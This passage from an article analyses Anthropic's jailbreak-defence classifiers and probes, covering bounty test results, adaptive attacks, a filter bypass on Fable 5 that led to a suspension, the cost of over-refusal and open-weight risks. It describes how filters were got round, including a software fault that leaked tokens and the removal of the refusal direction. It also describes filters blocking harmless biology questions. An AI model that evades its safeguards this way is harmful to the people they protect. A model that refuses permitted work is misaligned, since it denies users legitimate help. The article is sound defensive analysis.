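Another problem was that each training label applied to a whole exchange. In a conversation that reaches lemonade at the sixth message, the first five messages may be identical to those of an innocent chat about summer drinks. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers instead gave most weight to the parts of the exchange with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the beginning as harmless and change its estimate later.

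When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two values of z, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, which indicates much less suspicion than the probe's value alone. Combining the two helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two classifiers improved detection less because their results were more alike.

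The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
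| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The best-supported result is the fall in running costs. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on robustness is more limited because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as weak as the cascade of two classifiers, attackers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Together, the three systems that read both sides had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old pair's rate. That comparison is rough too, since the questions, payments and protected models changed between tests.

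Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation, using the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' study. The drop is only about a third when measured against the old pair in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. At 0.05%, the system would block about 500 exchanges in a million, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. The rate can be this low partly because the filters cover only a few kinds of weapon, so they would not stop a persona from producing racist abuse.

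### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can do well against a fixed collection of jailbreaks because nobody wrote them to beat it. Li and colleagues' human testers showed this with CYGNET. The linear probe's best result, an attack success rate of about 1.4%, also came from a fixed set of about 7,000 stored exchanges. The human testing of the finished system is better evidence because those attackers could change their approach when an attack failed.

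A long bounty programme can miss jailbreaks. No participant found one that answered all eight questions against the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The 1,736 hours spent testing the final system without finding a universal jailbreak show that one is hard to find, at least for people with the testers' skills and incentives.

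Other companies' layered defences have also failed under adaptive attack. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall success rate of 58.5% against vision-language models with several safeguards, and 52.8% against commercial models.

Testers also need to attack the complete product. During Sharma and colleagues' programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a fault in the software around the output filter had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

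### The filters on Claude Fable

Anthropic screens its Fable models with classifiers that check both requests and answers. Its posts about Fable 5 mostly describe what these classifiers block rather than how they work, so the figures for the probe and cascade, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, may not apply to them. The system also handles flagged requests differently, passing them to an older Claude model, which may answer them.

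The cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four groups. They should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that both hired testers and criminals do, such as developing exploits. Anthropic expects to allow much of the low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large part of it as a safety margin. The classifiers should leave benign work, such as debugging, alone.

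A safety margin, which means blocking requests that score somewhat below the level of serious harm, gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose danger is scored from 0 to 10, serious harm starts at 7, and a disguise makes any request look 2 points safer. A filter that blocks from 7 upwards would let through a disguised request whose true danger is 8, because it would score 6. A filter that blocks from 4 upwards would stop it, and would let through disguised requests only if their true danger was below 6. However, it would also block honest requests that score between 4 and 7.

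Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way to get the model, despite its filters, to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, 2026, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it could not check nationality in real time.

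Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

*AI 173 AI Pauses*, a commentary from the weeks of the suspension, argued that no repair was possible, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what the flaw was. On this view, a developer has to either allow such requests or remove much of the model's ability to program.

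The 99% figure does not refute this argument, because it applies to one technique, and the extra false alarms are what we would expect if the argument were right. But Anthropic wants to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find, which is a narrower task than separating attack from defence. A filter might be able to judge how hard a flaw is to find even if it can't judge what the user will do with it. Anthropic would have to change what the filter blocks whenever a competitor's model improved.

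### What over-refusal costs

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even "What is protein?" moved a user to a weaker model, though the question later received a normal answer. Anthropic made this choice knowingly, explaining that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the filters.

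In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and research with dangerous uses, but the announcement doesn't give the share it missed, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy rather than leniency.

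Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, rather than refusing them, reduces the harm from false alarms. Someone who asks about a blood test still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A virologist benefits less from this fallback, because the weaker model may lack the ability the work needs. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

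For such users, Anthropic is turning to access controls. Its verification programme gives life-science professionals more permissive filters on some models. Verification establishes who is asking, which no prompt can prove. It does not help a novelist or a hobby programmer, who has no credentials to show.

### Holding a model back until the filters improve

By November 2026 Anthropic had made the opposite choice from the one it made with Fable 5, pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no fixed end and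 is separate from the delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

A failure rate that is tolerable for a model that knows textbook chemistry may be too high for one that can outperform experts, because each successful jailbreak gives an attacker more capable help. The filters had therefore not necessarily become worse. Broad blocking could in principle compensate, as it did for biology on Fable 5, but it prevents more legitimate uses as a model becomes useful in more fields that can also cause harm.

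### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic can hold back a model or retrain a filter because every request passes through its computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone running the model can leave out the filters and system prompt, and can weaken its refusals by removing the refusal direction. A better filter, like the one Anthropic trained in June, would protect only the copies whose owners chose to install it.

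Developers' remaining option is to try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model by unlearning, or to leave it out of the pretraining data. Sharma and colleagues note that unlearning often fails to erase the knowledge fully. Filtering avoids that problem, but developers have to decide what to leave out before training and can't easily revise the list when a new threat appears.

Filters are still worthwhile when a company runs an open model as a service, since its customers cannot switch them off. However, a customer can still download the same model and run it without the filters.
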